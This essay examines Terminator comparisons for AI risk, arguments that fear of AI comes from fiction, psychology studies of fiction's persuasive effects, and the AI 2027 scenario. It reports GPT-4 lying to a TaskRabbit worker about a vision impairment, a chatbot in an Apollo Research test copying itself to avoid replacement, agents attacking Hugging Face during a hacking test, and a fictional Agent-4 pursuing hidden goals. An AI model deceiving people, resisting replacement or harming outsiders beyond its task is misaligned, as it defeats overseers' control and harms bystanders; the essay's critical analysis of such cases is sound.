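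A year later, the pseudonymous blogger skluug (2022) answered yes to Yglesias's question in *AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not*. People may one day build an AI that is more powerful than they are and does not share their goals. This possibility makes a good film plot, and it is also why some researchers are worried. Yglesias (2022) agreed the following month in *The case for Terminator analogies*.

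They disagree with Piper about both accuracy and tactics. Accuracy is easier to check because the characters explain the war in only a few lines.

### Why Skynet attacks

The usual complaint is that Skynet is malicious and a real AI wouldn't be. In a 2018 interview, the writer Sam Harris told Yudkowsky that spontaneous malice was a "cartoon fear", and Yudkowsky complained about journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article about the subject. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016), a report for policy-makers, likewise contrasted malevolent machines such as Skynet with the indifferent ones that researchers worry about.

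As skluug points out, this malice isn't in the Terminator films. In the first, Kyle Reese, a soldier from the future, explains that people trusted new defence computers to run everything, and that the system "saw all people as a threat, not just the ones on the other side". In the second, a reprogrammed Terminator says that when Skynet became self-aware, people panicked and tried to pull the plug. Skynet then launched its missiles at Russia, knowing that the Russian counterattack would kill its enemies at home. Neither character mentions hatred. Critics may be thinking of *The Matrix*, in which a machine compares humanity to a plague.

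skluug takes the speeches as examples of instrumental convergence. The second film fits well, but only that film includes the plug, and neither character says what Skynet wanted to survive for. Yglesias supplies the missing step when he writes that Skynet can't achieve its goals if it's dead. The same events would follow if Skynet simply valued its own survival.

Yglesias instead reads the first film as a story in which someone told Skynet to eliminate threats, and it concluded that everybody was one. That is closer to the fable of King Midas than to self-preservation. HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, is a clearer example of instrumental convergence than Skynet. It turns on the crew after they discuss shutting it down, because it thinks being shut down would endanger the mission.

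### What the films get wrong

The comparison fails in several other ways.

- A cyborg travels back in time to kill the resistance leader's mother. Nobody who compares AI risk to the films means this part, although it takes up most of the running time.
- People fight the machines on roughly equal terms. Reese calls Skynet "a new order of intelligence", but apart from the trick with Russia it does little that a competent general couldn't. skluug thinks the reason is that there would be no film if people had no chance, which is the kind of distortion Bostrom described, and concludes that the real danger is "worse than Terminator".
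- Skynet builds humanoid soldiers. Butterick, in *Domination*, calls this the "Skynet fallacy", because a machine that wanted to defeat people would have simpler and cheaper methods.
- Skynet turns dangerous when it becomes self-aware. The argument for AI risk doesn't require this, because a system with no experiences at all could still pursue a goal.
- A single system becomes a threat to everyone 25 days after going online. Yudkowsky and Bostrom have described something similar, but other researchers think it more likely that disaster would come about in other ways.

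Dylan Matthews, a journalist at Vox, relied on that last disagreement in "AI disaster won't look like the Terminator. It'll be creepier." He described two scenarios by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In one, AI systems seek influence, which Matthews took to mean that they would be good at persuading people. Christiano replied that he had meant influence over resources in general, with control of the military as "a central example", and that this scenario "really is more like Terminator". According to skluug, Matthews also misdescribed the film as a story in which people build Skynet to slaughter other people. A commenter under skluug's post, evidently Matthews, admitted that he hadn't seen the film in a while.

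The *Terminator* films get Skynet's motive roughly right but most of what appears on screen wrong. Yglesias suggests that when AI safety researchers are asked whether their work is about *Terminator*, they should say "Basically!" and then explain that they worry about Skynet's decision, which happens off screen, and not about androids with shotguns.

skluug suspects that people who reject the comparison mostly want to avoid sounding silly, and accuses them of motivated reasoning, though not of lying. It may not work as a tactic either. A listener who hears that AI risk is nothing like *Terminator*, and then hears a description of machines exterminating humanity, will wonder what they have misunderstood. On the other hand, Piper was right that many people remember the shotguns. Yglesias's answer works only if the conversation lasts long enough for the second half of it.

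Whether famous films help a cause is a separate question. skluug quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who thinks *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* helped win support for tracking asteroids. But the films followed recent news of a comet hitting Jupiter, and Ord wasn't optimistic about repeating this success with other risks. Yglesias admits he doesn't know how much public awareness of AI risk matters.

Yglesias also draws a policy lesson from the films. In *Terminator 2*, Sarah Connor tries to prevent the war by destroying the research that leads to Skynet, but the third film reveals that she only delayed it. Yglesias finds this realistic, arguing that military rivalry with Russia and China would keep such research going and that an American ban would amount to unilateral disarmament. He may be right about the rivalry, but Sarah's failure is no evidence for it, because the filmmakers needed Skynet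 to exist for a third film. A comparison with fiction can easily turn into the fallacy that Yudkowsky described, even when the writer has real reasons available.

### "That's just science fiction"

Some people use the resemblance to end the discussion. Butterick quotes a US congressman who favoured light regulation and said that the possible harms of AI "do not include an army of evil robots". Yglesias recounts that the BBC compared *Terminator* to *Jaws*, which made people afraid of sharks in a way that didn't match the science. The BBC also quoted Edward Grefenstette, a research scientist at Facebook, who said of an uncontrollable AI like the one in the film, "that's not going to happen".

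Some harms from AI appeared in science fiction before they happened, so a danger's appearance in science fiction isn't enough reason to dismiss it. In Damon Knight's story "Thing of Beauty" (1958), a man enters a machine's drawing in an art competition, claims that his nephew drew it, and wins. In 2022, an image made with the AI program Midjourney won a prize at the Colorado State Fair. In "Judgment Day", a 1953 comic by Al Feldstein and Joe Orlando, robots discriminate against other robots because of the colour of their casing. In Asimov's "All the Troubles of the World" (1958), the authorities put a man under house arrest because a computer has predicted a murder, and the arrest makes the murder more likely. Someone who takes biased algorithms and predictive policing seriously can't consistently dismiss extinction from AI merely because it happens in films.

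Most people who call AI risk "science fiction" are probably making a reasonable objection, which is that nothing like it has happened and nobody can explain how it would happen using only technology that people understand. The scenarios also tend to rely on other inventions that exist only in stories, such as advanced nanotechnology or a sequence of words that takes control of a person's mind. If the danger feels close anyway, stories may be the reason.

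Knight's lucky guess does little to weaken this argument, because science fiction is also full of faster-than-light ships, teleportation and antigravity, and none of these seems to be on the way.

The strength of the reasonable version depends on what AI can do at the time. The BBC supported its dismissal by saying that AI systems could just about play board games or recognise faces, and were a long way from controlling a body. Its remark about board games is now badly out of date. Yglesias called the body a red herring, because Skynet did its damage with missiles, which a computer can obviously launch. He thought the real question was whether AI could become general and improve quickly. In April 2022 he pointed to a program that had just beaten eight world champions at bridge and to new systems that drew pictures from descriptions.

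The reasonable version also doesn't apply to some accounts of the danger. For example, skluug's two possibilities don't involve nanotechnology. Eden complained in 2016 that critics often attacked film plots instead of the researchers' hypotheses, and that some even attributed those plots to writers who had distanced themselves from them.

### The argument from fictional origins

Some critics make a stronger claim. They think stories explain why people believe in AI risk in the first place.

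The literary scholar Teresa Heffernan gives the most detailed version of this history in *Orga is not Mecha* (2023). She begins with the mathematician Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control in the way Butler describes in *Erewhon*. She thinks Turing missed the joke. The Erewhonians destroy every machine invented in the previous 271 years, a limit they chose after arguing for several years about whether a device for wringing out laundry was dangerous. Butler later said the debate illustrated a "specious misuse of analogy".

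I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, wrote in the 1960s that it was sometimes worth taking science fiction seriously. Stanley Kubrick then consulted Good and Marvin Minsky when he made *2001*, and HAL has inspired AI researchers ever since. Heffernan describes this as a circle in which fiction takes the place of proof. Her psychological explanation is that people in the AI industry can't face the environmental and social damage they are doing, so they unconsciously replace it with a fear of rogue machines.

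In *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025), the artist and researcher Dejan Grba puts more weight on religion and money. He observes that many stories about superintelligence could replace that word with "magic" or "deity" without changing the meaning. He also notes that the leading AI companies warn about catastrophe and then argue that only companies like themselves should be licensed to build the most advanced systems.

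The science writer Philip Ball, in Prospect in October 2026, argues that the AI industry has exploited a tradition that includes *Frankenstein*, Skynet and *R.U.R.*, the Czech play that introduced the word "robot". He accepts that AI is already doing harm through stolen work, disinformation and the power it gives to a few companies. Amanda Gefter, in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (April 2026), calls frightening stories about chatbots "marketing copy".

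These writers also have objections that don't depend on where the idea came from. Their claims about its origin, however, add up to what philosophers call a debunking argument, which tries to undermine a belief by explaining why people hold it. In steps, it goes like this:

1. People believe that AI might destroy humanity because of stories, and because the belief serves their interests or emotional needs.
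2. The stories, interests and needs would have produced this belief whether or not AI was dangerous.
3. The believers have no other good evidence.
4. Therefore, the belief is unjustified.

Even if every step is right, AI might still be dangerous. The conclusion is only that nobody has a good reason to think so.

#### Did the belief come from stories?

Heffernan's history shows that Turing and Good had read fiction and said so, but not that they relied on it. In the passage she quotes, before mentioning Butler, Turing gives his own reasons for thinking that machines would soon overtake people: they wouldn't die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. Good claimed that an extremely intelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He then added that he found it curious that people seldom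 made this point outside science fiction. Both men may have been wrong, but readers can judge their reasons without considering the fiction.

Critics also disagree about Butler. The Common Reader's *AI's Ethics Are Evolving…into Satanic Blood Rituals* treats him as a forecaster who "saw what was coming". If Heffernan is right that Butler was joking, Turing misread a satire, but that has no bearing on whether machines can overtake people.

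Scientists' predictions can also influence fiction. HAL resembles the scientists' predictions partly because Kubrick sought and followed their advice. skluug thinks the stories and the worry about AI have the same source, since a novelist and a researcher can both ask what would happen if people built something smarter than themselves that had different goals.

Writers have offered many rival explanations of the belief. Heffernan suggests displaced guilt about the climate, Grba adds religious longing, and Gefter and Ball emphasise commercial interest. Gefter also quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who likes the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang's suggestion that people imagine an AI pursuing one goal at any cost because they know corporations that behave like this. Several of these causes could contribute at once, but none of the writers measures how many believers each one accounts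 for. Commercial interest can't explain Turing's belief, because he had no AI product to sell. It also fits badly with the case of Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely about the dangers.

#### When an origin matters

A belief can start in a novel and still be well founded, so tracing a fear to fiction is no reason to dismiss it. In 1932, the physicist Leo Szilard read *The World Set Free*, H. G. Wells's novel about a war with atomic bombs. The next year he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, and he later kept his patent on it secret, partly because Wells had shown him what it might lead to.

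But Szilard had a mechanism as well as the novel, and other physicists could examine it, even though nobody yet knew of an element that would make it work. The case shows only that critics have to examine the reasons for an idea as well as its origin.

The origin of a belief matters a great deal when a person has no other reason to hold it. Someone who fears AI only because of *Terminator* should stop relying on that fear once they notice where it came from.

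The resemblance also matters when people rely on someone's judgement and can't check how that person reached it. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, warning that companies were "gambling with our lives". His post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, supported him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%.

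Ball objects that journalists hardly asked where such claims came from and assumed that the people who make the technology must know best. The debunking argument is most useful here. There is no accepted method for calculating a figure like Hubinger's, so it must depend partly on his intuition, and anyone who borrows the figure has reason to ask what shaped that intuition. If science fiction did much to shape it, the figure would deserve less weight, but Ball doesn't show that it did.

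People who put the risk close to zero face the same question. Piper complained that silly films make people dismiss AI risk, so some of that confidence may come from Hollywood too. Experiments can measure how far films move opinion in either direction.

### Evidence from outside fiction

The claim that believers have no other evidence is harder to defend now that their case rests partly on how AI systems have behaved. In her essay, Gefter compares two popular accounts of this behaviour with the transcripts.

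The historian Yuval Noah Harari has told audiences that OpenAI's model GPT-4 couldn't solve one of the visual puzzles websites use to keep out bots, so it hired a human through TaskRabbit. In his account, when the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. Harari leaves out that, as the transcripts show, the researchers had told GPT-4 to hire someone and had given it a TaskRabbit account, a credit card and the name Mary Brown. They also communicated with the worker on its behalf and reminded it what it was doing when it lost track. OpenAI's published account also left out the prompts and the help.

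Hinton told a London audience in July 2025 about a chatbot that learned researchers were going to replace it and copied itself to another server. He concluded that it "really doesn't want to be shut down". Gefter found that the researchers, at the testing organisation Apollo Research, had instructed the chatbot to promote renewable energy "at all cost" and told it that nothing else mattered. They then gave it an email saying that the company no longer had that aim and was replacing it for that reason. The email also described how the chatbot might copy itself. Hinton told Gefter that he had relied on a paragraph in Anthropic's description of its Claude 4 models, so he may have had a different test in mind.

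Gefter is right that both stories became more frightening when people left out what the researchers had done, but the researchers' actions don't explain all of the behaviour. GPT-4 invented the vision impairment itself, which Gefter finds perhaps a little scary, though she adds that it was built to produce plausible text. In the Apollo test, the researchers supplied a goal and the chatbot copied itself to achieve it, roughly as instrumental convergence predicts. Hinton relied on the same idea in his reply to Gefter. The test can't show how often a chatbot would do this under ordinary instructions, which don't tell it that nothing else matters.

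Mitchell thinks Hinton's argument misunderstands intelligence. If you ask a person to fetch a cup of coffee, they don't try to accumulate all the world's resources or make sure that nobody can stop them. That is a good objection to the idea that every goal leads to a struggle for power. But the same person would step out of the way of a car and try another café if the first one was closed. People protect themselves and work around obstacles to reach a goal, but they don't go to those extremes because they also care about other things. The disagreement is about whether an AI would have similar concerns to restrain it.

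The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo has a different objection, that a system can care about its survival only if it has something like a body that it must constantly maintain, as a living cell does. Survival would then be its most basic goal and not a means to something else. A chatbot isn't like this, because nothing it says affects whether it continues to exist. Gefter concludes that there is no reason to fear an AI will develop a will to live and destroy people to avoid being shut down, unless people tell it to.

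Di Paolo may be right about caring, but an AI system doesn't need to care about anything to do harm. Mitchell herself told Gefter that AI systems with access to your bank account could have catastrophic effects "even if they're just role-playing".

The Hugging Face attack, which METR described in its August 2026 report, targeted a real company. Fortune (2026) called it a "tangible example" of AI going rogue and doing things that would be crimes if a person did them. It also suggested that anxiety about the attack helped Coxon's warning spread. If so, some people who became worried in September were reacting to a real event rather than to a film.

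Gefter wrote her essay before the attack, but her method applies to it. That means asking what people told the agents to do, what tools they provided and what the retellings leave out. The agents were taking a hacking test, which makes it less surprising that they hacked something. They never discussed escaping, so the attack is poor evidence of a will to survive. It is much better evidence that AI systems can pursue an objective in ways their developers didn't intend and harm people outside the test, so the case for that risk no longer depends on fiction.

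Extinction is a much larger claim. In City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could 'kill all humans'*, Hubinger says he thinks the risk from current models is low. He worries about superintelligence, which he thinks could arise when AI systems improve themselves. A critic can therefore accept everything in METR's report and still reject his 10% estimate. To argue from the attack on Hugging Face to human extinction, one has to claim that future systems will be far more capable, will still pursue objectives their developers didn't intend, and that people won't be able to stop them.

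## How much does fiction change what people believe and do about AI?

Psychologists who study how fiction affects belief have mostly studied beliefs unrelated to AI. Their participants read a story about a kidnapping or a murder, then answer questions about toothbrushing, exercise or psychiatric patients. The stories change some of their answers, usually slightly. There is less evidence about AI, and much of it comes from surveys and interviews, which can't separate the influence of films from everything else that shapes an opinion.

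### False facts in stories

Marsh, Meade and Roediger (*Learning Facts From Fiction*, 2003) had people in three experiments read short stories containing claims about the real world and later take a general knowledge test. Correct facts in the stories helped readers answer the questions, but readers who had read a false claim often gave it as their answer. Later research found that people do this even when they knew the right answer beforehand. Marsh, Balota and Roediger (*Learning facts from fiction*) found the same effect of false claims in healthy older adults.

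Warning readers doesn't seem to help much. *Learning errors from fiction* (2006) reports that students who were told the stories contained errors relied on those errors as much as students who weren't told. Making the stories easier to read, which should have left more attention for checking, made no difference either. Few people check for errors as they read a novel, and even students who had to press a key each time they noticed one still picked up some false facts, though fewer than other students did.

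These false beliefs would matter less if they soon faded. Appel and Richter (2007), in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, tested this with 81 people in Cologne. Fifty-eight read a 19-page story about a kidnapped student whose characters mention 16 supposed facts, half of them false (for example, that exercise weakens the heart and lungs). The other 23 read a story that mentioned none of them. Half of the participants rated their agreement with statements on these topics on a nine-point scale right after reading, and the other half did so two weeks later.

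People who had read a false claim agreed less with the truth than the comparison group did, by 0.34 points immediately and 0.61 points after two weeks. True claims made no significant difference, probably because most readers already believed them. The psychologists measured effect size with partial eta squared, the share of otherwise unexplained variation in the answers that a factor accounts for. Whether a claim was true or false accounted for 7% immediately and 28% after two weeks. They call the 28% very large, though the shift in agreement was well under one point out of nine.

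The evidence that the effect grew is weaker than the evidence that it existed. Different people answered at the two times, and each group had only 29 readers. The statistical test compared true claims with false ones, and that gap widened from 0.34 to 0.76 points partly because agreement with the true claims rose a little. The effect of the false claims alone grew by 0.27 points, which chance could easily produce given standard errors of 0.13 in each group.

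Psychologists call such a delayed increase a sleeper effect, and it is notoriously hard to reproduce. The basic effect of false claims on readers' beliefs has been reproduced more reliably. Appel and Richter adapted their story from one that American researchers had used in several earlier experiments, which also found that readers' beliefs moved towards the story's claims. One of those experiments found that students were harder to persuade when the story was set at their own university, but later experiments failed to reproduce that result.

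*Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) combined 14 studies that compared a single story with a factual message, such as a brochure. The stories had more effect on attitudes and intentions, both immediately and after a delay, but the two did not differ in their effect on beliefs. Both may have changed beliefs, since the factual messages were also meant to persuade. This suggests that a leaflet may teach facts about AI as well as a novel does, provided people read the leaflet.

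### Absorption and forgetting

The usual explanation is that people absorbed in a story are less inclined to dispute its claims, and that they later remember a claim but forget it came from fiction, as Harms did with Disney World.

*The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (Green and Brock, 2000) uses "transportation" for the state in which a story takes up a reader's attention, feelings and mental images. People argue with an advertisement because they expect it to mislead them. But arguing with a thriller would spoil it, and a reader may be too busy wondering what happens next to think of an objection.

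In the psychologists' first experiment, 97 students read "Murder at the Mall", in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death. The story is true and comes from a doctor's book about dying, but the psychologists told some students it was a newspaper report and others it was fiction. The students then answered questions about their beliefs and rated how absorbed they had been. The more absorbed students thought stabbings were more common, by about 0.4 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary). In a later experiment with 274 students, the difference was about 0.3. More absorbed students also tended to favour restricting psychiatric patients' freedom, but that difference was less reliable.

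The fiction label made almost no difference to how absorbed the students were or what they believed. The label was in bold type at the top of the first page, yet about a third of the students couldn't correctly say afterwards whether they had read fact or fiction. Among those who answered correctly, students who thought the story was invented gave higher estimates of violence than students who thought it was true.

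These comparisons don't establish that absorption changed anyone's mind, because people who already thought shopping centres were dangerous might have found the story more gripping. Green and Brock checked this by asking 50 students about their beliefs several weeks before they read the story, and those beliefs didn't predict who became absorbed. In another experiment with 258 participants, they gave some readers instructions that made the story less absorbing, and those readers' beliefs were less in line with it. This is better evidence that absorption changes beliefs, although such instructions could also change how people read in other ways.

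Some direct evidence supports the idea that absorbed readers dispute a story less. When Green and Brock asked 69 people to look for false notes in the story, the more absorbed readers found fewer. Green and Appel (2024) reviewed later work and still list reduced resistance as a likely result of absorption.

The evidence about forgetting is less direct. Marsh and her colleagues found that people could usually identify which facts had come from a story soon after reading it, but were less accurate after about a week. Appel and Richter think this explains their result, but acknowledge that they didn't test the explanation. They suggest testing this by reminding people of the story just before asking about their beliefs. If the effect grows because people forget the source, the reminder should eliminate the growth. *Memory of fictional information* (2023), a theoretical paper, proposes that memory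 mostly keeps fact and fiction apart but allows some fictional information to influence beliefs about the real world.

Readers are less likely to correct a belief about superintelligence that they picked up from a novel than a belief that exercise weakens the heart, because they can't look up what a superintelligence would do. But "AI will destroy us" is the central message of some films, and viewers may be more wary of it than of a character's passing remark about toothbrushing.

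### Surveys and interviews about AI

In *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, the political scientist Drezner attributes the popularity of *Terminator* comparisons to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging by whatever examples come easily to mind. History has few examples of technology nearly ending the world, so people use fictional ones. He is surprised that they don't draw on fiction more often.

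Most people have seen at least one film about AI. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19% of respondents had seen none of several such films. This makes the films' influence hard to study, because there are few people to compare viewers with, and people who have seen neither *The Terminator* nor *I, Robot* probably differ from viewers in more than their taste in films.

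A 2019 survey by Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal presented people in the UK with eight common stories about AI, four hopeful and four frightening. According to Kelley and colleagues, a strong majority of the eight caused more concern than excitement, which must have included some of the hopeful ones. But the survey measured reactions to the ideas, and the thought of machines taking over might alarm people whether or not they had seen it in a film.

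Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* says a public opinion study at the University of Texas at Austin shows that entertainment strongly shapes people's perceptions of AI. The article gives no figures, and an opinion study can usually show only that people with different viewing habits hold different opinions, not that their viewing caused the difference.

In a 2018 survey experiment on autonomous weapons, or "killer robots", the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter found that people who had watched more of the frightening films about armed AI were more opposed to these weapons. The association was stronger among heavy viewers whom the researchers had reminded of such films before asking. The researchers varied only the reminder, so the experiment shows that bringing up films can affect how people answer a policy question. It doesn't establish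 that years of watching them changed people's views, since people who already distrusted military technology may have chosen different films.

Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, focused more on what people could imagine than on what they feared. They interviewed 60 university students in non-technical subjects in Budapest, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25. They asked each student to describe a very bad future with AI, a very good one, and, separately, the future they expected.

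The students found bad futures easy to describe, and about a third named a film in doing so. One answered, "Like the Matrix!" Their descriptions of good futures were short and vague, mentioning better healthcare and education and more security but little about how anyone would live. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the "AI futures imagination gap". Only 15 of the 60 students said they liked science fiction, so most had absorbed its plots without being fans.

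Most students thought that milder versions of the films' problems might occur, but didn't think the films themselves would come true. Yudkowsky would object to their starting from a film, though a student who starts with a robot war and ends up worrying about dependence on machines may have reached a sensible conclusion.

Vicsek and Pinter argue that films have given people detailed templates for disaster and very few for success, and that people who can't picture a good future will find it hard to demand one. The interviews can't establish that films caused the gap. Good futures may be harder to describe, because a war has sides and battles, while much of what people hope for is an end to bad things. It would help to know whether the students would have been just as vague about a good future without AI.

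### Two experiments from 2026

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested the common complaint that writing about AI in human terms misleads the public. They randomly assigned American adults to read one of five packets made from published articles, and analysed the answers of the 815 who passed a reading test. Four packets gave neutral explanations of either language models or recommendation systems. Two of these used human terms, such as "how they think", and the other two replaced them with phrases such as "the mechanisms behind them".

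The choice of words had almost no immediate effect. When the researchers combined the two technologies, the evidence favoured no meaningful difference on 12 of 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. The experiment therefore gives little support to critics who blame words like "think" for public fear of AI, though small effects could still build up over years of reading.

The fifth packet contained articles warning of catastrophe. The 97 people who read it did become more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing could make AI systems safe. The Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a change with how well they fit no change, were about 147,000 for the effect on society and 37 for safety testing. These numbers measure the strength of the evidence that opinions changed, not the size of the change.

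The result was inconclusive for the question closest to AI risk, which was whether people might lose control of AI. Readers' views about machines replacing workers changed little, if at all.

The result for safety testing is also less certain than its Bayes factor suggests. The researchers always asked one set of questions before the reading and a different set afterwards, so the second set may have drawn more pessimistic answers regardless of the reading. The question about society was the same both times. For this packet, they compared people's answers with their own earlier answers, not with those of a group that had read something else. They measured the change only straight after the reading, and all of the reading was non-fiction. The experiment shows that people can change some of their opinions about AI in a single sitting, which is a reason to think a film could change them too,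 but it doesn't show that films do.

Harms thinks fiction has an advantage over articles because readers may treat an article's author as an opponent but don't feel the same need to argue with a character in a novel. To test this, researchers could give one group a story about losing control of AI, another an article making the same claims, and a third something unrelated, then question all three again some months later.

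In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing the effect of imagined futures, but on subjects other than AI. They built an AI system that helps people write a story about their own lives in a possible future. It asks about a person's circumstances, writes an opening scene, and suggests the next few words whenever the writer pauses. In one experiment, with 1,007 participants, the imagined problem was a 14-month wait for a medical specialist after cuts to science funding. In the other, with 894 participants, it was a cyberattack on satellites.

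Some participants wrote these stories. Others read a ready-made story about the same issue, or used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table shows how many standard deviations more the personal stories affected people than the two alternatives did.

| Issue | What the researchers measured | Compared with reading a ready-made story | Compared with unrelated writing |
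|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding | How close the issue felt | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Science funding | Support for action | 0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellite security | How close the issue felt | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Satellite security | Support for action | 0.54 | 0.67 |

Writing the stories made both problems feel closer by about the same amount, but it changed views on satellite policy much more than views on science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that people had already made up their minds about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage over the previous two years. They didn't test this directly, and the experiments differed in other ways, including their questions. If this explanation is right, stories about AI could probably change opinions more before AI was in the news every day.

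In the satellite experiment, the most common criticism was that the story was implausible, and one person called it "a bit too doomsday to be believable". In the other experiment, some writers became so interested in their own medical troubles that they lost sight of science funding. A novel meant to make readers worry about AI could fail in the same ways, if readers don't believe the catastrophe or care more about the hero's problems than about the policy. The researchers asked participants about their views immediately afterwards, so nobody knows how long the effects lasted.

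### *WarGames* and the asteroid films

A film can matter a great deal by changing the mind of one powerful person, such as a president. In June 1983, Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. According to Harms, Reagan then ordered a security review and got the answer, "Mr. President, the problem is much worse than you think."

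According to the journalist Fred Kaplan, who wrote a history of American cyberwarfare, Reagan described the plot at a White House meeting a few days after seeing the film and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether it could really happen. Vessey answered about a week later. In September 1984, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145, which set a policy for protecting the government's computers and communications.

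For an anecdote, this is good causal evidence. Reagan asked about the film within days, a named official looked into it, and a directive followed. But the film wasn't the only influence. Its writers had consulted Willis Ware, a RAND Corporation computer scientist who had been warning about the security of shared computers since 1967, so the film repeated a warning experts had already given. That same summer, newspapers reported that a group of teenagers from Milwaukee had broken into real computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. The government might well have issued a similar directive without *WarGames*, perhaps later. The film's clearest effect was to make Reagan ask a question, which he reasonably put to someone who could check the answer.

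Other examples are weaker. Harms suggests that Reagan's plan for a missile defence system may have been influenced by *Murder in the Air*, a 1940 film starring Reagan, but admits that this could be a coincidence. He also mentions reports that Joe Biden became concerned about AI after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film. Bruce Reed, the aide who told reporters about it, left open the possibility that Biden was already worried, and officials had been working for months on the AI order that Biden signed in October 2023.

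Lists like this leave out the films that leaders watched and forgot. They also leave out films that leaders remembered but that had no obvious effect on policy. Reagan was so fond of *The Day the Earth Stood Still* that, according to Harms, he repeatedly told Colin Powell and Mikhail Gorbachev that an alien invasion would bring their countries together. To estimate how often films change policy, we would need to know how many films leaders found just as memorable but did not act on.

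The effect of the asteroid films that Toby Ord credits with helping planetary defence is harder to judge. *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* both came out in 1998, the same year that NASA adopted the goal of finding, within a decade, 90% of the large asteroids that pass near the Earth. But a NASA study had proposed such a search in 1992. The films may have increased support for it, or the comet that hit Jupiter in 1994 may have encouraged both the search and the films. In that case, the search might have gone ahead in much the same way without the films. There is no evidence comparable to Reagan's question to Vessey to help decide between these explanations.

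In both cases, experts already knew fairly well what to do, and it cost little compared with the danger. Astronomers needed telescopes and time to use them, and government computers needed better security. But people who worry about AI disagree about whether to pause development, regulate it or do more research on alignment. If a film led a president to ask whether AI could destroy humanity, the answer would depend on whom the president asked.

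### Do stories steer regulation?

Narratives might also influence policy by limiting which options people consider. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) makes this argument about AI. It examines sociotechnical imaginaries, which are shared pictures of the future that a technology will bring. The people who hold them believe them, so they aren't fiction, but like stories they can have heroes, villains and an ending.

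They compare three texts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, warns that superintelligent AI would probably wipe out humanity and calls for an international effort to halt or strictly control its development. The investor Marc Andreessen, in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", presents technology as the answer to every material problem and regulation as an obstacle. The Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, focuses on the harm AI does to marginalised communities now and defends their right to refuse it.

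Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that each picture of the future makes some policies seem natural and others pointless. Someone who expects extinction will want central control, and someone who expects abundance will want the government not to interfere. They also think all three groups treat the future as more settled than it is, which leaves less room for practical regulation that can change as people learn more.

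The comparison shows that these groups' pictures of the future fit their policies, but not which came first. An investor who already dislikes regulation has a reason to prefer a picture of the future in which regulation does the harm. A researcher may support a halt because of technical arguments and tell a story about extinction only to explain them. The charge of fatalism also fits the first text poorly, because calling for a halt would be pointless if people had no choice about what to build.

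Oldenburg and Papyshev claim only that the narratives have the potential to change laws, and none of this establishes that they did. Their examples suggest that the most frightening narrative isn't always the most influential. They credit the critics of present-day harms, not those who warn of extinction, with informing the European Union's AI Act. They also cite a study of 302 responses to a draft of that Act, which found that groups often described AI and its dangers in conflicting ways. Those responses went to the people writing the law, so they are closer to policy than a manifesto is. Someone would have to compare them with the changes lawmakers made to the draft to find out whether any of the descriptions had an effect.

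## Are detailed AI scenarios forecasts or stories?

Some writers want readers to believe their stories about AI, or at least to believe that something similar could happen. The best known of these stories is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which describes how AI might develop from the middle of 2025, often month by month. It is a scenario, a dated narrative of a possible future offered as an aid to forecasting. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. The group later wrote AI 2040, the plan that Nicholas Decker criticised.

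In the story, an American company called OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research. By March 2027 it has systems that write code better than any person, and by the end of the year they have helped build a superintelligence. China steals one of the models and tries to catch up. OpenBrain's researchers then find signs that their newest system, Agent-4, is working towards goals of its own, and a committee must decide whether to keep using it. In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using it, and AI systems eventually kill almost everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the company replaces Agent-4 with systems that people can monitor. Humanity survives, although a few people end up with enormous power.

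### What the authors claim for their stories

Kokotajlo and his co-authors present *AI 2027* as a forecast. "Our goal is predictive accuracy," they write. They call the scenario their best guess, but also one of many possible futures. It can be both, because even the most likely course of events may be unlikely.

The date in the title caused similar confusion. In November 2025, the authors added a note explaining that they had thought 2027 the most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly what people can), but that their median dates were somewhat later. A forecaster's median is the date by which they think the event is 50% likely to have happened. If they think a long delay is possible, the median falls after the most likely year. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, had a median of 2030 for the coding milestone that the story puts in March 2027.

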